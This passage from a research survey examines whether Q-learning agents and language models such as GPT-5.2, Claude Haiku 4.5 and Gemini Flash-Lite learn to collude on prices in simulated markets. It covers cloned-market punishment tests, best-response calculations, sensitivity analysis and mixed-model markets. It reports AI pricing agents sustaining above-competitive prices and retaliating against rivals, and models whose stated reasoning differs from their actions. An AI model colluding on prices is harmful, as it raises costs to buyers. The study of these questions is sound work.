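Then they forced one firm to raise its price to the monopoly level of 1.925. In 960 pairs the rival cut its price, to an average of about 1.51, and the market then recovered in the same way. A rival that uses low prices to deter undercutting has no obvious reason to do this, since the other firm's price rise sends it customers. Epivent and Lambin (2024), in *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes*, had already found such price wars after price rises, and also found that firms may settle on outcomes worse than the Nash equilibrium and punish departures from them.

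A response to price rises doesn't refute the punishment reading, because firms can threaten to punish any departure from the usual prices. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic collusion*, reply that even the textbook strategy of permanent punishment responds to price rises. They concede that it is puzzling for firms to learn this by trial and error.

Two firms would respond to any disturbance, up or down, with fairly low prices if each firm's table held a high price for the situation it normally faces and lower prices nearly everywhere else. Training could produce such a table. Calvano and colleagues started each table with the values that would be correct against a rival that picks prices at random. In the logit market, the best allowed price against such a rival is about 1.58. A firm sees most other situations mainly while its rival is still experimenting heavily, so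 it may have little reason to move far from that price in those situations.

### Why prices come back

When both policies are frozen, today's pair of prices determines tomorrow's. With only 225 possible price pairs, the market must eventually repeat one, and from then on it follows the same cycle. (A constant price is a cycle of length one.) Lopes de Moraes and De Losso traced all 225 starting points for each of their 1,024 trained pairs of agents. For 914 of them, every starting point led to the same cycle. These agents return to their usual prices after any disturbance because there is no other cycle for them to enter.

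A return to earlier prices is weak evidence of a strategy, because untrained pairs often do the same. In the same test, pairs of tables filled with random numbers returned to their earlier prices in 70% of trials, compared with 99% for trained pairs, although the random pairs took 14 periods on average instead of 5.

A real punishment scheme can have a single resting pattern, although Lopes de Moraes and De Losso treat such a pattern as their pivotal evidence against one. Suppose the two bakeries, which can charge €3 or €4, each charge €4 if their prices matched yesterday and €3 if they didn't. Game theorists call this rule win-stay, lose-shift. According to *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (2025), the most successful Q-learners in a stylised market learn it.

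If one bakery undercuts, it earns €180 that day instead of €150. Both shops then charge €3 for a day, earning €100 each, and return to €4 the day after. The cut gains €30 and costs €50 a day later, so it loses money whenever δ is above 0.6, and longer plans do no better. Prices return to €4 from every starting point, just as in the 914 pairs, yet the punishment is real. To tell whether a reaction deters cheating, a researcher has to measure what cheating costs, not where prices end up.

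### The best plan against a frozen rival

The forced cut tests only one way of cheating. After one period, the firm goes back to its learned policy, which may handle the unfamiliar situation badly, whereas a firm that had planned the cut would also have planned what to do next.

Once the rival's policy is frozen, a researcher can compute the best plan against it exactly. The rival's next price depends only on the last pair of prices, so the other firm faces an ordinary single-learner problem with 225 situations and 15 possible prices in each. One way to solve it is to start with a guessed value for every situation. The computer then repeatedly replaces each value with the highest available sum of immediate profit and the discounted value of the next situation, until the values stop changing. The final values are the most that any plan, however long, could earn against that rival from each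 situation.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso agree with the original study about the one-period cut, which lost money in 946 of their 1,024 pairs (92%). On average, it gained 0.035 at first and lost 0.208 afterwards. But the best plan earned 17.5% more than the learned policy on average, and 93.7% more in the most extreme case. Only 124 of the 2,048 firms were playing a best response, and both firms were doing so in only one pair.

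A 17.5% gain is large. When two firms both charge 1.78, each earns 0.322 per period, and undercutting a rival that never reacted would raise that by only about 10%. Part of the difference may come from pairs with unequal prices, in which the higher-priced firm has more to gain.

A longer plan can be profitable even when a single price cut loses money, because the firm bears the cost of the price war once but can profit indefinitely from what follows. Suppose a cut from 1.78 and the resulting price war cost a firm 0.173 on balance, the average in these simulations. If the firm then returns to 1.78, the cut was a mistake. But suppose that after six periods it could steer the market to a point where it charges 1.66 and the rival's table keeps the rival at 1.82. It would earn 0.368 per period from then on. At δ = 0.95, the extra profit is worth about 0.67 today, so the plan gains about 0.5, or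 nearly 8%. A table whose less-visited rows contain more or less arbitrary prices can easily have a weak spot like this.

These results seem to contradict the loss of only 0.2% in the original study. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think this figure measures what a firm could gain by changing one price and then following its learned policy again. That is plausible, because Calvano and colleagues describe solving a system of linear equations, and a full search for the best plan isn't linear.

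If no single change raised a firm's profit in any of the 225 situations, no plan of several changes could raise it either, and the two measures would agree. But Calvano and colleagues report an average loss of 1.8% across all situations, nine times the loss in the usual ones. The firms therefore make mistakes outside their usual prices that a longer plan can correct.

The fixed limit on training time explains some of the 17.5% gain, but not all of it. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso retrained five pairs under the original stopping rule, a one-period cut still lost money in all five, and the best plan still gained 10.4% on average. Five pairs are too few to estimate the size of the gain precisely.

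They also matched each trained firm with a scripted rival that cooperates until the other firm undercuts it and then charges the Nash price forever. Within four periods, 77% of the trained firms had undercut it, and they never got the cooperation back. Firms using hand-written tables of the same size punished correctly, so the table format was not the obstacle. But the trained firms had never met such a rival and couldn't learn during the test, so the result shows that they had no general ability to recognise a threat and is weaker evidence of how they treat a familiar partner.

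### Firms that meet a stranger

We might expect a firm that has learned a strategy to use it against a new rival. When Calvano and colleagues paired firms from different runs and let them keep learning, the profit index fell from 0.85 to about 0.20. It then recovered most of the way in less than a tenth of the original training time.

Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2021), in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, used the same demand but allowed 20 prices, and froze the policies before rematching them. When policies were matched with ones they hadn't trained against, profits fell to about the Nash level and stayed there. They call this overfitting, because each policy is fitted to the behavior of one training partner. In the larger test by Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, the price index fell from 0.669 to 0.134 over 2,000 random matchings.

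A collapse like this doesn't prove that the original pairs lacked punishment. Two firms that can both punish may punish each other forever if one enforces a price of 1.70 and the other 1.85. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso therefore also matched firms from pairs that had settled on the same price, and the index fell just as far, to 0.138. But they averaged over all 225 starting points. Two newly matched firms that had each shared a constant price of 1.78 with their old partners would stay at 1.78 if they started there, since each would see exactly what it saw in training. They lose the ability to return to that price from other starting points.

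Firms can also pass the test without being able to punish a rival for cutting its price. Eschenbaum and colleagues trained firms that could see only their own last price, so they couldn't tell when a rival had cut its price. In the versions of the market with higher costs, these firms also learned to earn high profits, and they earned virtually the same against rivals they hadn't trained with.

Courthoud (2021), in *Algorithmic Collusion Detection*, finds that firms that don't react to their rivals can keep prices high by learning to punish themselves. If a firm departs from its usual price, it then sets prices that hurt it, which can keep it from drifting away from a high price. This would not stop a rival with a different policy from undercutting the firm, because the firm would not respond to the cut.

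### High prices without threats

According to Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, den Boer and colleagues showed that a pair of policies can pass the forced-cut test without being an equilibrium or a punishment scheme. They concluded that a proper test has to check every possible deviation. They did this for two allowed prices by listing all the cases, but with 15 prices there are far too many to list. The exact best-response calculation finds the best deviation without listing the others.

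Banchio and Mantegazza described one way prices can stay high without punishment, which they called spontaneous coupling. In their model, as Calvano and colleagues summarise it, two learners without memory play a game much like that of the two bakeries. If the bakeries had no memory, each would keep one estimate for €3 and one for €4, and would correct only the estimate for the price it had just charged.

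The coupling could work roughly as follows. While both shops charge €3, each earns €100 a day, which lowers its estimate for €3 until it falls below an old, optimistic estimate for €4. Because the shops have had the same experience, they switch at about the same time, and both find that €4 earns €150. Eventually one tries €3 again and earns €180 while the other earns €30, and both return to €3. They spend part of their time at the high price, although neither has enough memory to punish a price cut. The effect disappears if the shops experiment more, or if they update all their estimates at once, a remedy that Asker and colleagues also studied.

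*Learning to Charge More* (2025) studies pricing games with any number of firms and proves a lower bound on the probability that Q-learners lock in at fixed high prices when they stop experimenting. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) argues that high prices without threats needn't result from poor optimisation, because a firm that deploys a pricing algorithm commits itself to that algorithm's behaviour.

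Lopes de Moraes and De Losso conclude that collusion survives in their market because the firms never try the profitable deviations. This can't fully explain cooperation among Q-learners in general. In *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, Meylahn and Schäfer (2026) found that learners that never stop experimenting could still spend most of their time on cooperative strategies such as win-stay, lose-shift. Their game has only two actions and four situations, so a learner can test each combination often. Genuine punishment may well be easier to learn there than in a market with 225 situations.

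### The case for genuine collusion

Calvano and colleagues defend their reading by varying the firms' memory and the weight they give future profits. In their 2023 experiment, two firms sold identical products that cost 1 to make, and customers paid up to 2. Firms with no memory that experimented at random almost always settled on about 1.07, the lowest allowed price above cost. Impatient firms with one period of memory also priced competitively. Only patient firms with memory earned more than 80% of the monopoly profit.

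Firms without memory or patience generally did not end up with high prices, as a punishment scheme predicts, because retaliation needs both. The exception was firms that relied on very high starting values instead of random experiments. They ended up with high prices even without memory or patience, when threats can't work. Calvano and colleagues call this outcome spurious collusion.

The memory comparison is good evidence that rivals' future reactions influence what the firms learn. If the high prices came only from a general failure to learn, removing memory should not have eliminated them. The evidence from patience is harder to interpret because, as Calvano and colleagues noted in 2020, δ also affects how quickly a firm updates its estimates. Neither comparison shows that the learned reactions make every form of cheating unprofitable.

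### Language models in cloned markets

Language models are harder to test because the same prompt can produce different answers, so a rival may cut its price by chance. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, dealt with this by cloning a running market, including each firm's history and the random draws still to come. They forced one firm in the clone to cut its price for a single period, then compared its rival with the same rival in the original market. When they cloned markets without forcing a cut, the answers in both copies were identical in 94% to 98% of calls to models on their own servers, but in only 23% to 45% of calls through OpenAI's interface. These chance differences make the estimates for OpenAI's models noisier but not biased.

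Tran and Yu express the response as a share of the cut. If both firms charge 1.81 and one cuts to 1.63, the response is 1 when the other also cuts to 1.63. A firm that only maximises its current profit also lowers its price after a rival's cut, by 0.29 to 0.44 of the cut. Tran and Yu therefore call a response punishment only if it is larger than that and the original cut is unprofitable.

The test was checked on agents known to punish price cuts. The response was 1.72 for a language model instructed to answer price cuts and 1.30 for Q-learners in the standard pricing game. In both cases, the cut lost money.

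Researchers also used placebos, agents that can't be colluding. In one simulated market, traders who know an asset's value move the price against themselves if they trade too much, so a cartel of them would hold back. Patient Q-learners did so, and closed 86% of the gap between the Nash equilibrium and the cartel. But Q-learners that optimized only for the current period, and so couldn't be deterred by later punishment, held back even more. The real cause was a learning bias that led the traders to give up on large orders that had turned out badly because of random noise.

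Changing the currency can reveal another kind of misleading pattern. Multiplying every price and cost by ten doesn't change the underlying market, so an equilibrium keeps the same score on the collusion index. Tran and Yu trained Qwen3-0.6B, a small open language model, against copies of itself, and it learned to charge its cost plus 0.50, close to the Nash margin of 0.47. When they multiplied prices by ten, the Nash margin rose to 4.73 but the model still added 0.50, which shows that it had learned a fixed number that was near the equilibrium only in the original currency.

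#### Equal profits, different reactions

Tran and Yu also trained the model against two scripted rivals. One copied the model's price from the previous period, so it matched any cut one period later, and the model learned to keep its price high. Because this rival never cut first, the model could not learn how to respond to a cut.

The other rival charged the monopoly price but cheated in about half the periods by cutting it 10% to 25%, unless the model deterred it with a costly price war. The model learned to match these cuts, which paid off immediately because the rival returned to the monopoly price anyway.

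Tran and Yu then paired each trained model with a copy of itself. These are the results for the first seed:

| | Trained against the price-copier | Trained against the cheater |
|---|---|---|
| **Usual price** | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| **Profit, as a multiple of Nash profit** | 1.50 | 1.49 |
| **Response to a 10% cut** | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| **Gain from the cut, in periods of Nash profit** | +0.39 | −0.18 |

The pairs' prices and profits are practically identical, but only the cheater-trained pair makes a 10% cut unprofitable. This result is fragile, since it held in four of nine seeds, and only narrowly in two of those four. In three seeds the cut was profitable, and in the remaining two the copies undercut each other into a price war. The runs show that such training can produce enforcement, but they are little evidence of how often it would.

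Even the pairs that enforced a high price did so only against larger cuts, because under the logit formula a small cut can be profitable even when the rival matches it. Suppose both firms charge 2.00 and one cuts its price. If each then copies the other's last price, they take turns being the cheaper one. With a 5% cut, the firm that cut first gains 0.051 in one period and loses 0.047 in the next, so the cut is profitable. With a 20% cut, it gains 0.094 and loses 0.190. With a 10% cut, it gains 0.088 and loses 0.097, which is close enough to breaking even that small differences between seeds can change the result.

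None of the language models learned to answer cheating with a price war, although this would have stopped the cheating and been profitable. In each of the nine training runs, the models tried it only 5 to 23 times in about 40,000 replies to a cheat. When Tran and Yu replaced one reply in ten with a price war during training, the models learned to wage one in all four runs tested. In three of those runs, they did so only in situations like those where the researchers had forced a price war. Q-learners, which try every price, found the strategy in 49 of 50 runs, but they had 30 times as much experience. A strategy may therefore be missing because the agent rarely tried it, even if it would be profitable.

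#### What prompted models write and do

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had earlier reported that language models collude when prompted to set prices, without further training. According to Tran and Yu, the evidence for punishment was that a firm's price tended to follow its rival's previous price. Fish and colleagues also studied what the models wrote, and restarted the models with plans they had planted.

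Tran and Yu reproduced the statistical link using a model that they told to care only about its current profit. Its prices still followed its rival's, with a coefficient of 0.21. Firms that only respond to current prices can therefore look as if they are punishing a rival in such an analysis.

Models' written responses are also a poor guide to their behavior. Several open models wrote about price wars or retaliation but never retaliated. GPT-5.2 mentioned them in 46% of its responses and matched a forced 10% price cut, but it reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions. Tran and Yu didn't test GPT-4, the model Fish and colleagues studied, so their results weaken the earlier evidence but don't show that GPT-4 did not punish.

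### Two verdicts on the same Q-learners

Tran and Yu conclude that Q-learners punish price cuts, while Lopes de Moraes and De Losso conclude that the same kind of Q-learners, in the same market, don't deter them. They agree that the rival responds to a one-period cut and that the cut usually loses money. Tran and Yu count this as enforcement, whatever rule produces the response. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso require that no plan for cutting prices be profitable, and usually one is. The cheater-trained language models would also fail this stricter standard, since 5% cuts are profitable.

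So the Q-learners do punish price cuts, but not enough to make every cut unprofitable. A rival that lowers its price for only one period will usually lose money, but one that can study the policy or experiment with longer plans will probably find a profitable plan. The exact calculation assumes that the policy stays fixed, so the 17.5% gain would last only until the other firm's software adapted.

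### An order for the tests

The tests work best in an order that catches faulty measurements and simple explanations first:

| | Test | What the result can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | Run the planned tests on hand-written punishers, fixed prices and random tables | The test is unreliable if it misses the punishers or flags the others |
| **2** | Train firms without memory, without patience or without a rival | If prices are just as high, threats are not needed to explain them |
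| **3** | Change the currency unit | If the index moves, the firms are following a numerical habit, not an equilibrium |
| **4** | Force cuts and rises of several sizes and lengths in cloned markets | If the response is no larger than a profit-maximiser's, there is no sign of punishment for those deviations |
| **5** | Compute the best plan against each frozen rival | If any plan pays, deterrence is incomplete |
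| **6** | Rematch the frozen firms with strangers | If prices collapse, the firms can't reproduce the outcome with a new rival |

Changing the currency matters mainly for language models and neural networks. A Q-learning table identifies a price only by its position on the list of allowed prices, so multiplying all prices and values by ten doesn't change the agent's choices.

For a policy too large for the exact calculation, a researcher can train challengers against it instead, as when testing an equilibrium.

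Rematching comes last because its result is hard to interpret until the researcher knows how each firm reacts to a price cut. A firm that always charges 1.78 will still do so against a rival it did not train with. Two firms that punish price cuts may keep punishing each other indefinitely if they learned to sustain different prices.

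## Varying the assumptions

Even a strategy that passes these tests may appear only in the simulated market where the firms learned it. Researchers chose how many prices to allow, how fast experimentation fades and when to stop the run, and other choices might have produced a different strategy. Sensitivity analysis means varying these choices to see which conclusions still hold.

### Listing the assumptions

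The assumptions fall into three groups. Market assumptions include the number of firms, their costs and what each firm can observe. Learner assumptions include the algorithm, the learning rate and the discount factor. Measurement assumptions, which are the easiest to forget, include the length of training, the rule for discarding runs and the choice between a price index and a profit index. Switching indices requires no new simulations, because the same runs supply both.

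The researcher then picks a low, a middle and a high value for each assumption, if possible from data on real markets, and runs the simulation with different combinations of them. The researcher should report how far the result moved and whether it changed sign. Calvano and colleagues' profit index fell sharply, from 0.85 with two firms to 0.56 with four, but the firms still earned well above the Nash profit. A change in an effect from +0.05 to −0.05 is much smaller, but the original claim no longer holds.

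Deng and colleagues found a reversal of this kind when they lengthened the memory of Q-learning firms from one period to three. Prices fell if each firm remembered both firms' prices, but rose if it remembered only its own. The fall may be weak evidence about the effect of memory, though. With 15 allowed prices, three periods of both firms' prices give about 11 million situations and 171 million entries in each firm's table. Each firm trained for only a million periods, so it visited less than 1% of its table. A test of longer memory here needs to vary training time as well.

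### What each method costs and misses

Suppose a study has eight assumptions with three levels each and uses 20 seeds per setting. Testing every combination takes 3⁸ = 6,561 settings, or 131,220 runs. At ten seconds per run, that would take one processor about 15 days.

Varying one assumption at a time requires far fewer runs: 340, across 17 settings. The researcher changes a single assumption, records the result and returns to the baseline before changing the next.

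Morris screening also changes one assumption at a time, but it keeps each change. The researcher starts from a random combination of assumptions and continues until all eight have changed. One such path has nine settings and gives one measured effect per assumption. Ten paths take 90 settings, or 1,800 runs, and give ten effects per assumption, each with the other assumptions at different values. The average absolute size of those ten effects shows how much the assumption matters, whereas in a plain average, positive and negative effects would cancel. The spread of the ten effects shows whether the effect depends on the rest of the setup, although a nonlinear effect also produces spread.

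Sobol's method, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol, divides the variance of the results among the assumptions. If Y is the result and X_i the value of assumption *i*, that assumption's own share is

Var(E[Y | X_i]) / Var(Y)

The researcher fixes one assumption, averages the results over all the others, and measures how much this average changes as the fixed value varies. A second figure, the total share, also includes every interaction that involves the assumption. With *N* random draws and *k* assumptions, the usual design needs *N*(*k* + 2) settings.

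| Method | Settings | Runs with 20 seeds | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| **One at a time** | 17 | 340 | All interactions |
| **Morris, 10 paths** | 90 | 1,800 | Which assumptions interact with each other |
| **Sobol, 500 draws** | 5,000 | 100,000 | The direction of effects, and which assumptions interact unless the researcher also computes shares for pairs |
| **Every combination** | 6,561 | 131,220 | Only what happens between or beyond the chosen levels |

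In a simplified version of what Calvano and colleagues found in 2023, the profit index is 0.8 if firms are patient and have a memory, and 0 otherwise. If the baseline firms have neither trait, varying one assumption at a time shows no effect from either, and the researcher concludes that neither matters. If the baseline firms have both, each assumption seems to account for the full 0.8. Morris screening gives effects that are sometimes 0 and sometimes 0.8, which shows that the effect of memory depends on something else but doesn't identify what. If each condition holds in half the draws, Sobol's method assigns a third of the variance to memory, a third to patience and a third to their interaction. But it would give the same shares if memory and patience together lowered profits by 0.8 instead of raising them.

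A sensible compromise is to screen the assumptions first, count how many of each one's ten effects are positive and how many are negative, and then run every combination of values for the few assumptions that matter. For three assumptions, the second stage adds only 27 settings and 540 runs.

Random variation between runs limits how small an effect screening can detect. With the run-to-run standard deviation of 0.184 that Lopes de Moraes and De Losso measured, an assumption with no effect would still show an average absolute effect of about 0.05. Screening also requires the levels of each assumption to have an order. Q-learning and PPO have no natural order, so it is better to repeat the screening for each algorithm.

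### Learning from prices not charged

Whether high prices appear at all can depend on how the learners update their profit estimates. Conjeaud (2026) reports in *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* that Asker, Fershtman and Pakes traced collusion among Q-learners without memory to updating only the estimate for the price just charged. If firms also update the estimates for prices they didn't charge, using the profit those prices would have earned, prices can fall to the competitive level.

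The two bakeries show why. Suppose each has no memory and updates both of its estimates every evening. Let D be the estimate for €3 minus the estimate for €4. If the rival charged €3 that day, €3 would have earned €70 more than €4 (€100 instead of €30). If the rival charged €4, it would have earned €30 more (€180 instead of €150). The value of the next day is the same for both prices, because neither bakery will remember today, so it cancels out:

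new D = (1 − α) × old D + α × (70 or 30)

Wherever D starts, it moves into the range from 30 to 70, and both bakeries end up charging €3.

The calculation doesn't carry over to firms with a memory. Today's price then affects how the rival behaves tomorrow, so the value of the next day no longer cancels, and a firm can learn that a price cut brings retaliation. Updating all the estimates therefore removes high prices that rest on a missing comparison, but not necessarily those sustained by the threat of retaliation, so it also helps distinguish the two.

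It also requires a firm to know what it would have sold at other prices, and few firms do. According to Conjeaud, Asker and colleagues also tried a weaker version in which firms know only that demand falls as the price rises, and collusion still dropped substantially. So the conclusion is sensitive to a little economic knowledge that a real pricing program could easily include.

### Firms with unequal settings

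Deng and colleagues gave two Q-learners different learning rates, using six pairs drawn from 0.01, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.5. The faster learner usually charged less and earned more. The gap was large for 0.5 against 0.01 and small for 0.5 against 0.1. Halving an estimate's error takes 69 updates at a rate of 0.01 and one at 0.5, so the slower firm may not have finished learning.

Grondin, Charpentier and Ratz (2025), in *Beyond Human Intervention*, fixed the speed at which one firm's exploration faded and varied the speed for the other. The firm that explored for longer earned more after training, because it could still adapt once its rival had settled into a fixed policy. Outcomes in which both firms earned well above the Nash profit became hard to reach.

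Both results suggest that the firm that can still adapt earns more. But *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* describes pairs of settings in which a slow, cautious and short-sighted learner earned more than a fast, patient rival that explored a lot. The paper selected these pairs because neither firm could gain without the other losing, so they aren't a direct test. How the studies measure profit probably explains some of the difference. The other two score the firms on profits late in training or after it, when most experiments are over. This one averages profits over all 40,000 rounds, so any profit a firm loses by experimenting lowers its score.

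### Mixed algorithms

Deng and colleagues also put different algorithms in the same market. First they froze a trained Q-learner and let a deep-learning rival adapt to it. The Q-learner went on charging about 1.80 (1.75 when its rival used PPO), and the rival settled at about 1.60. In the logit market, the most profitable single-period reply to 1.80 is 1.61, so the rival had learned to undercut by close to the most profitable amount. Its profit index was above 1, and the Q-learner's was around 0. Both prices were still well above the Nash price, which limited customers' gains.

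Deng and colleagues tested DQN against PPO in two parallel markets. Each algorithm learned in one of the markets, and they copied the updated policies across every 1,000 periods. In the PPO market, PPO's price settled near the Nash price while DQN's rose towards the monopoly price, and PPO took most of the profit. In the DQN market, the two charged similar prices on average. They conclude that mixing algorithms makes high prices less likely.

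The design makes this hard to judge because the DQN firm that overcharged in the PPO market had apparently learned its policy in the other market, where a high price may have been a good response. Neither market shows what would happen if both firms learned from the same sales.

### Four language models in one market

The widest test of mixing models so far is *Who Leads and Who Collects*, which put small, cheap models from four providers into the four-firm logit market: Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 nano and a DeepSeek Flash model. All had reasoning switched off or set to the minimum. The paper tested eleven compositions: four with a single model, six with two models running two firms each, and one with all four models. Each composition had 20 runs of 200 periods, and the results come from the last 50 periods of each run.

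In the single-model markets, the profit index was 0.79 for Claude, 0.72 for Gemini, 0.24 for DeepSeek and −0.15 for GPT. The table compares each mixed market with the average of the single-model markets for the same models.

| Models in the market | Profit index, unmixed | Profit index, mixed | Price, unmixed | Price, mixed | Runs that settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemini and Claude** | 0.76 | 0.92 | 2.10 | 2.08 | 20 of 20 |
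| **Gemini and DeepSeek** | 0.48 | 0.73 | 1.90 | 1.82 | 14 of 20 |
| **Gemini and GPT** | 0.29 | 0.35 | 2.46 | 2.06 | 1 of 20 |
| **Claude and DeepSeek** | 0.52 | 0.33 | 1.71 | 1.56 | 16 of 20 |
| **Claude and GPT** | 0.32 | −0.04 | 2.27 | 1.55 | 3 of 20 |
| **GPT and DeepSeek** | 0.04 | −0.11 | 2.07 | 1.55 | 2 of 20 |
| **All four** | 0.40 | 0.02 | 2.08 | 1.41 | 5 of 20 |

The paper concludes from the profit columns that mixing raises collusion when Gemini is in the market. The price columns suggest the opposite, since the mixed price is lower in all seven rows, though only slightly in the first two. The two measures disagree because firms in some single-model markets charged more than a cartel would. Four of the 20 all-Gemini markets stayed stuck at a price of 3.00, where each firm earned less than half the Nash profit. A partner that pulled Gemini's price down towards the monopoly price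 of 2.05 therefore raised the firms' profits while lowering the price buyers paid.

The individual effects are also uncertain. None of the seven changes in profit is significant in the study's main test after correction for multiple comparisons. The effect for Gemini and GPT was −0.30 in the first ten runs and +0.43 in the second ten. The evidence is strongest for the market with all four models, where profit fell by nearly the same amount in both halves of the runs.

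#### Who leads and who profits

Opening prices explain much of the pattern. Gemini firms always opened at 3.00 and Claude firms at 2.50 (220 cases each). Prices then fell for about 30 periods, after which Gemini and Claude firms almost stopped changing theirs. Markets with a Gemini firm therefore tended to settle at higher prices. GPT firms kept making small adjustments, and two of them were enough to keep prices changing in most markets.

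The model that kept the price up did not earn the most. In the markets with two models, DeepSeek earned more than Claude, Claude more than Gemini, and all three more than GPT. When Gemini competed with DeepSeek, for example, Gemini's average price was 1.85 and DeepSeek's 1.79, and their profit indices were 0.59 and 0.87. Under the logit formula, a six-cent price difference is enough to produce a profit gap nearly that large, but the formula does not explain why the price difference lasted. Once the market had settled, Gemini firms lowered their price in only 22% of the periods immediately after a rival undercut them.

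The paper states that the same order appears when all four models compete, but its figures show Claude first with 0.16, then DeepSeek with 0.12 and Gemini with 0.09. The ranking will change anyway as providers replace their models. The more durable lesson is that a mixed market doesn't behave like the average of its parts, so a result for four copies of one model is weak evidence about four different ones.

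### Results that held up

High prices have survived some changes to the market that might have been expected to end them. In the standard market, demand is the same in every period. In *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks* (Ye, 2025), demand switched at random between a weak and a strong state, and both firms saw the state before setting their prices. The firms sold identical products and the firm with the lower price served the whole market, so undercutting was most tempting when demand was strong.

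When firms were patient (δ = 0.96), the most common outcome was that both charged the same price whether demand was weak or strong. This happened in 49% of 1,000 sessions, and the firms in those sessions earned 81% of the best collusive profit on average. Across 100 combinations of learning rate and exploration speed, firms that followed this pattern earned between 65% and 90% of that profit. Cutting the price by the smallest possible step usually lowered a firm's profit, but raised it in 17% of cases when demand was weak and 31% when it was strong.

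The range of 65% to 90% shouldn't be generalized to all firms. At δ = 0.76, the most common pattern was a higher price in weak periods (2.11) than in strong ones (1.05). Rotemberg and Saloner predicted this pattern in 1986, reasoning that firms must lower the price in a boom to make undercutting less tempting. But profits were only 40% of the best collusive level, and about 55% of price cuts were profitable, so threats don't explain these prices well. The theory also predicts a switch between the two patterns at δ = 0.583, while the simulated firms charged more in weak periods mainly when δ was between 0.70 and 0.85.

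The patient firms charged a constant price when they remembered last period's prices but not last period's demand. When Ye let them remember both, they almost never charged a constant price, and in 57% of sessions prices were higher when demand was strong. The finding of high profits is robust, but the relation between price and demand depends on what the firms remember.

Friedrich and colleagues found collusion despite limited stock and a sales deadline, and it persisted when they changed the learning settings, with one exception. When they deliberately made the learning targets (the values towards which each update moves the network's estimates) unstable, the firms learned competitive replies instead. In one comparison by Deng and colleagues, two PPO firms selling identical products had a profit index near 0 with unlimited capacity, but 0.34 when each could serve at most 60% of the largest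 possible demand. Below a certain price, the capacity limit made undercutting less worthwhile.

### When firms choose their own settings

One objection to this whole exercise is that firms choose their pricing software and can adjust it, so they control the learning rate in a way they don't control customers' tastes. A sweep over all learning rates therefore gives weight to settings that no sensible firm would keep. The researcher should instead work out which settings firms would choose, given what their rivals choose, and study the market under those settings.

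*Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* does this for a market with seven prices in which the cheaper firm takes all the customers. Each designer picks a learning rate, an exploration rate and a discount factor from ten values each, which makes 1,000 settings per firm and a million pairs. Running each pair 40 times, at ten seconds per run, would have taken 4,630 days on one processor, and it took a week on many. Half the runs would have been enough, since the firms are identical and each pair has a mirror image. At the equilibrium described earlier, prices were noisy and only slightly above the competitive level. The paper concludes that the high prices in earlier studies require designers to coordinate their settings.

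It also concludes that no rational designer would let exploration fade over time, the way Calvano and colleagues did. That doesn't follow from the experiment, because the designers in it could choose only constant exploration rates.

Conjeaud seems to reach the opposite result. In Conjeaud's model, two players each choose a constant exploration rate for a memoryless Q-learner and care only about long-run average profit. Conjeaud proves that both earn more than the competitive profit in every equilibrium where neither player randomises that choice.

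The main step of the proof also works for the bakeries. Suppose one bakery never experiments and the other picks a price at random on 10% of days. Both eventually come to prefer €3, but the second still charges €4 on 5% of days, when it earns €30 and its rival €180. On average, it earns €96.50 a day and the bakery that never experiments earns €104. A firm can therefore always earn more than the competitive €100 against a rival that experiments by not experimenting itself, so it would never accept €100 or less in equilibrium. If neither experiments, they may by luck start out preferring €4 and keep charging it, so their expected profit is also above €100.

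The guarantee is weak, since €104 is far below the cartel's €150. It also holds only if the competitive price is the lowest on the price list, so that every experiment raises the price and benefits the rival. If the list included lower prices, some experiments could hurt the rival.

Conjeaud's simulations of the logit market have two equilibria, one in which neither firm experiments and one in which both experiment more than would maximise their joint profit. In a simpler game with two actions, the firm that experiments more discovers sooner that undercutting is profitable, and exploits its rival until the rival discovers it too. If it experiments too much, cooperation never starts, so it has nothing to exploit. With more players, each bears less of the damage it does to cooperation, and equilibrium profits fall further.

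The two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Conjeaud calls any outcome collusive if both firms earn more than the competitive profit, so the slightly raised prices in the other paper may well count as collusive by that definition. In both papers, firms that choose their settings selfishly collude less than they would if someone chose the settings for them jointly. Luo and colleagues' results for Q-learners with unequal costs also suggest this.

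Letting firms choose their software doesn't always lower profits, however. Ye compared firms whose software sees the state of demand with firms whose software doesn't. At δ = 0.76, each firm earned 3.38 per period if both could see it, 3.63 if neither could, and 1.92 if only one could. Each firm therefore does best to buy the same kind of software as its rival, so both matching choices are equilibria. When the software differed, the uninformed firm apparently treated its rival's lower prices in periods of strong demand as cheating and retaliated.

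A study should therefore sweep over customers' tastes, costs and the number of rivals. For settings that firms control, the researcher should find the equilibrium choice at each point of the sweep, or at least check whether one firm would gain by changing its settings alone. If a single supplier sets the software for both firms, the settings that maximise joint profit are the better prediction.

This replaces one assumption with another, because the designers in these models know what every pair of settings would earn. Finding this out for one small market took up to 40 million simulated runs. A real firm is more likely to keep its supplier's default settings, and a survey of those defaults would probably narrow the range of plausible results more than another sweep.

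## Simulating whole companies run by language models

Most of the firms described so far choose one number per period, usually a price. Real companies also order stock, advertise, fund research and expand capacity, and the payoff from each decision depends on the others. For example, a price cut earns little if the company has no stock to sell. A Q-learning table can't hold all these combinations, but a large language model can read a page of accounts and make all the decisions at once. Researchers have therefore begun using language models to run complete simulated companies.

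These firms also adapt differently. A Q-learner may need a million periods of trial and error. A language-model firm usually keeps the same network and adapts only by reading its latest results and its own earlier notes. It can start a price war in its first week because its training text described price wars. Experiments are therefore far shorter, but the word "emergent" means less, because a cartel among language models may come from the books and news stories they trained on, whereas one among Q-learners has to come from the rewards in the market. The cloned-market test for punishment still works as long as the researcher also copies each firm's notes.

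### Eight companies in one market

*CEO Arena* (Yan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) places eight companies, each run by a different language model, in one market for 500 simulated days. Every company starts with $500,000 in cash and the same stock of three products, which cost $26, $48 and $85 to buy and initially sell for $40, $75 and $135. Customers choose by a version of the standard logit formula that also covers quality, service and how well they know the firm. There are about 690 potential purchases a day, and a customer can always buy nothing.

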